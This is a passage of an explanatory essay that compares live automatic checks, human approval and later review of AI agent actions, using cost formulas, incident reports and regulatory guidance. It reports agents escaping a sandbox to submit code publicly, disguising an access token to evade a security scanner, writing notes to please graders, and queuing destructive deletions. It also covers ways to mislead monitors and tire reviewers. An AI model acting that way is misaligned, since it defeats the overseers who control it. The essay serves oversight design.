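Companies can lower the total cost by checking only the actions that could do serious harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in Codex, its coding product. An agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Only 3 of the denials ended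 with a question to the user. If all the harmful actions were among those 720, each checked action would be about 14 times as likely to be harmful as the average action. An average risk of 1 in 100,000 would become about 1 in 7,200, and the break-even point would fall from $1,750 to about $126.

Human approval is a far more expensive check. Ten seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour costs 17 cents, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At those rates, and ignoring wrong refusals, human approval of a 1-in-100,000 risk pays only if late discovery would add more than about $120,000 to the cost of the harm.

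### Five kinds of agent work

The non-profit Partnership on AI argued in 2025 that the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes of an action, whether people can reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do. The table uses similar tests and adds how fast harm spreads and whether anyone would notice it.

| Kind of work | Can people undo it? | How fast harm spreads | Would anyone notice? | Where the harm shows | Suitable check |
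|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting | Usually, until someone uses the draft | Slowly | The user, if they read closely | Mostly across many drafts | Later review |
| Code changes before merging (joining the main version) | Yes, from the version history | Not at all until merging, then fast | Sometimes, through tests | In the change and the code around it | Automatic review before merging |
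| Payments | For a short time | Slowly, unless the error repeats | The payer, when checking the accounts | In one large payment or many small ones | Fixed limits, a live check and a hold; later review for small sums |
| Messages and forms sent to outsiders | Rarely | Fast if public | Often nobody | In one message, if the checker knows the facts | Live check and later review of a sample |
| Actions on critical systems | Often not | In seconds or minutes | Yes, but too late | Usually in one action | Approval or a block in advance |

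Companies should choose between live checks and later review based on each action an agent takes, rather than the task it was given. The Medicare agent ran commands on a government server while doing research, a task that sounds like reading. Reading can wait for review while the agent keeps to sources it has permission to use, but any attempt to reach something else needs a live check.

Code is convenient to check live because changes already wait to be merged, and a check can run during that wait. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues warn that agents produce more code than people can review thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that an OpenAI model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. The model did significantly better when it could consult the whole codebase than when it read only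 the changed lines. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive, which indicates how useful they found the comments but doesn't measure how many faults the model missed.

How an agent expresses an action also affects whether a check can catch a mistake. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to insert text after line 12. If someone has changed the file since the agent read it, the text goes in the wrong place without raising an error. An instruction that quoted the preceding line would fail visibly. A payment request that names an invoice lets software compare the requested amount with the invoiced amount before the money leaves.

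A fixed limit can provide much of the live protection that payments need. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a payroll agent run by the company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the agreed limits. The ceiling caps the loss without relying on a model's judgement. It doesn't stop a slightly inflated expense claim, which someone still has to find in the accounts.

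Messages to outsiders are hard to take back because recipients may act on them. In July 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the OpenAI agent that escaped a sandbox to submit code to a public project where people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Six later record-setting entries used the agent's code, so withdrawing the submission would not have undone its effects. A monitor may be unable to tell whether a form is truthful, but it can check whether anyone asked the agent to contact the organisation receiving it. That check would probably have stopped the Philadelphia tip.

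Critical systems include power networks, hospital equipment and the live infrastructure that a company depends on. In one session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a review the next morning would have been too late to prevent the loss.

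Wrong blocks can also be dangerous on these systems. *Look Before You Leap* favours checking before an action because an agent can retry after a wrong block but may be unable to repair a silent mistake. This holds for most coding, but an agent with only seconds to stop an overheating machine may not have time to retry. If a wrong block cost $1,000 instead of $1, the check in the first example would cost about $4 per action, and the break-even point would rise to about $500,000. These systems need a safe fallback, such as an ordinary automatic cut-off, for when the check blocks an action.

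### Harm that shows only in a pattern

Some harms need later review even if a live check covers every action, because no single action looks wrong. Suppose a recruitment agent shortlists 30% of applicants from one group and 24% of equally qualified applicants from another. Most applicants in both groups are rejected, so nobody can tell from one rejection that the agent is biased. For this harm *d* is close to zero, so a live check on each decision is useless.

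A reviewer would need about 850 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 50 from each group apply every week, that takes 17 weeks. A company that deleted its records after 30 days would never have more than about 210 applicants per group to compare, while one that kept them for six months would have 1,300. The reviewer also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, sensitive information that the agent should probably not see.

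Human approval can also miss harm that shows up only across many decisions. IMDA describes X0PA, a recruitment software company whose product requires recruiters to approve shortlists and final selections. A recruiter can catch an agent that misreads an unusual career, but one who handles 20 applicants a week can't see a six-point difference between groups.

Reviewing patterns can work quickly when the action is reversible. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 its staff noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. One such note would mean little, but the pattern was a sign that the model was learning to please its graders. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from an earlier copy of the model, and changed the tasks.

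Other patterns develop within a single session. OpenAI described an agent whose access token kept triggering a security scanner. The agent split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when its program ran. OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. This case needs session monitoring. OpenAI now lets the user decide whether a paused session should continue.

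### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*, and companies rarely have a good one. If a company observes *n* independent actions without any harm, it can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. After a million harmless actions, *p* could still be as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, checking actions with $10,000 at stake would save an average of 2.4 cents per action, which is more than the check costs. The company would need to observe about 1.7 million harmless actions to conclude that the check costs more than it saves.

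Even then, the next million actions may differ from the last. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rare dangerous situations, so they tested Auto-review on synthetic ones, and it caught 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far. Tests like this help estimate *d*, but they can't show how often such cases occur. Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argues that restrictions on agents work only for failures people can predict, and that monitoring is meant for the rest. This is a good reason to monitor broadly when *p* is unknown, although monitoring also requires some idea of what to look for.

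The formula is unreliable for rare catastrophes. If an action could cause a $10 billion loss, the check in the first example is worth its cost when *p* is above about 1 in 570 billion, and no test could establish whether an agent's *p* is above or below that. Averages are also misleading when one loss would destroy the company or kill people, since later savings can't make up for it. A company should decide such cases by the worst plausible outcome.

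Sometimes the right choice is to keep an agent from acting, rather than to check its action live or review it later. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that is about to rely on a stored fact which may be false. The agent can act, verify the fact first, or do nothing. In this analysis, verification helps only in a middle range of stakes. Suppose the fact is false once in 1,000 times, a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and doing nothing costs $10. Leaving aside its own cost, the check is useful if a mistake would cost between about $1,100 and $90,000. Below that range, acting is better even after a warning. Above it, the risk that remains after an all-clear still costs more than $10 on average, so the agent should not act without a better check. This supports withholding some powers from agents altogether, an option the simpler formula leaves out.

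The terms also affect one another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. Because of approval fatigue, each check might be worthwhile on its own figures but lower *d* for all the others. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, cites Google DeepMind work that describes possible attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

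### The debate over live and later oversight

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI, a leading advocate of automatic intervention, called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The strongest evidence for this view is how poorly people performed in Anthropic's study. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, so adding a typical tester as a second check would have caught about 5% of them.

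But automatic checks have serious weaknesses. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and they warn that it can't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Mowshowitz objects that monitoring a model that constantly tries to escape is not a long-term solution, because the model will get better at escaping. OpenAI's tests give this objection some support. In a hacking exercise, its model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A change that makes harm 100 times rarer can prevent more harm than any monitor discussed here, but monitors are still needed for the harm that remains.

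Others give more weight to resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. If the live check in the first example also caught only a third of harmful actions, its break-even point would rise from $1,750 to $4,200, before counting any extra false alarms. According to oliviahelens's critical summary, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) also argues that resilience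 and risk management should be core parts of national AI strategy.

These arguments are mostly about society as a whole, but the idea also applies to a single company. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen proposes that agents' actions should have no lasting effect until someone has reviewed them. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions is similar, and it helps with errors that no monitor would recognise. However, correction only begins once somebody notices the harm, and some actions can't be reversed. Resilience is therefore the better choice where people will find out in time and can restore what they lose, but elsewhere it is a poor substitute for a live check.

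A third group doubts that human approval is real oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skills that supervision requires. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This weakens the case for approving plans instead of individual commands, since an agent can depart from even a carefully approved plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that if an agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible action, the person is notified but has no control.

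The evidence on routine approvals supports this group, but it doesn't show that people are useless. Testers did badly even before fatigue set in, so sending fewer requests is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses. These proposals are reasonable, but much of the research behind them concerns older kinds of automation, and nobody has yet shown how much they raise *d* for agents. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) treat auditing after the event, real-time monitoring and steering as separate practices, which is more useful for planning oversight than asking only whether a human is "in the loop".

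### What oversight rules and guidance ask for

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to watch for anomalies, avoid trusting the system too much, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. Overseers must also be able to reverse its outputs, which is impossible for some agent actions. Like the Act's logging rules, these duties do not apply yet and will not cover most coding and research agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that such frameworks rarely consider whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

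Singapore's guidance is more specific to agents, but it is not law. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, backed by automatic monitoring. High-stakes and irreversible actions involve a large Δ*L*, and unusual behaviour suggests that *p* may be higher than normal. The guidance gives no thresholds, so companies must still estimate the figures themselves.

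Industry has moved in the same direction. The *Singapore Consensus* reports on replies to a consultation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, and Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, named approval fatigue as a central weakness. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to sort agents' actions into three tiers by risk. It warns that agents can stall indefinitely if an approval request has no time limit. When a supervisor can't be reached, IMDA's default is to deny the action. Automatically refusing requests that pass a time limit would satisfy both AWS and IMDA, as long as refusing is safe.

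IMDA also recommends measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean that they approve without reading. This measure is weak for rare harms, because if one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer and one who approves everything will both have a rejection rate close to zero. IMDA also suggests tracking how quickly reviewers answer, which is more informative, but a slow reviewer may still miss the danger. A better test is to insert a few clearly dangerous requests that can't take effect, as Anthropic did in its study, and count how many the reviewer refuses.
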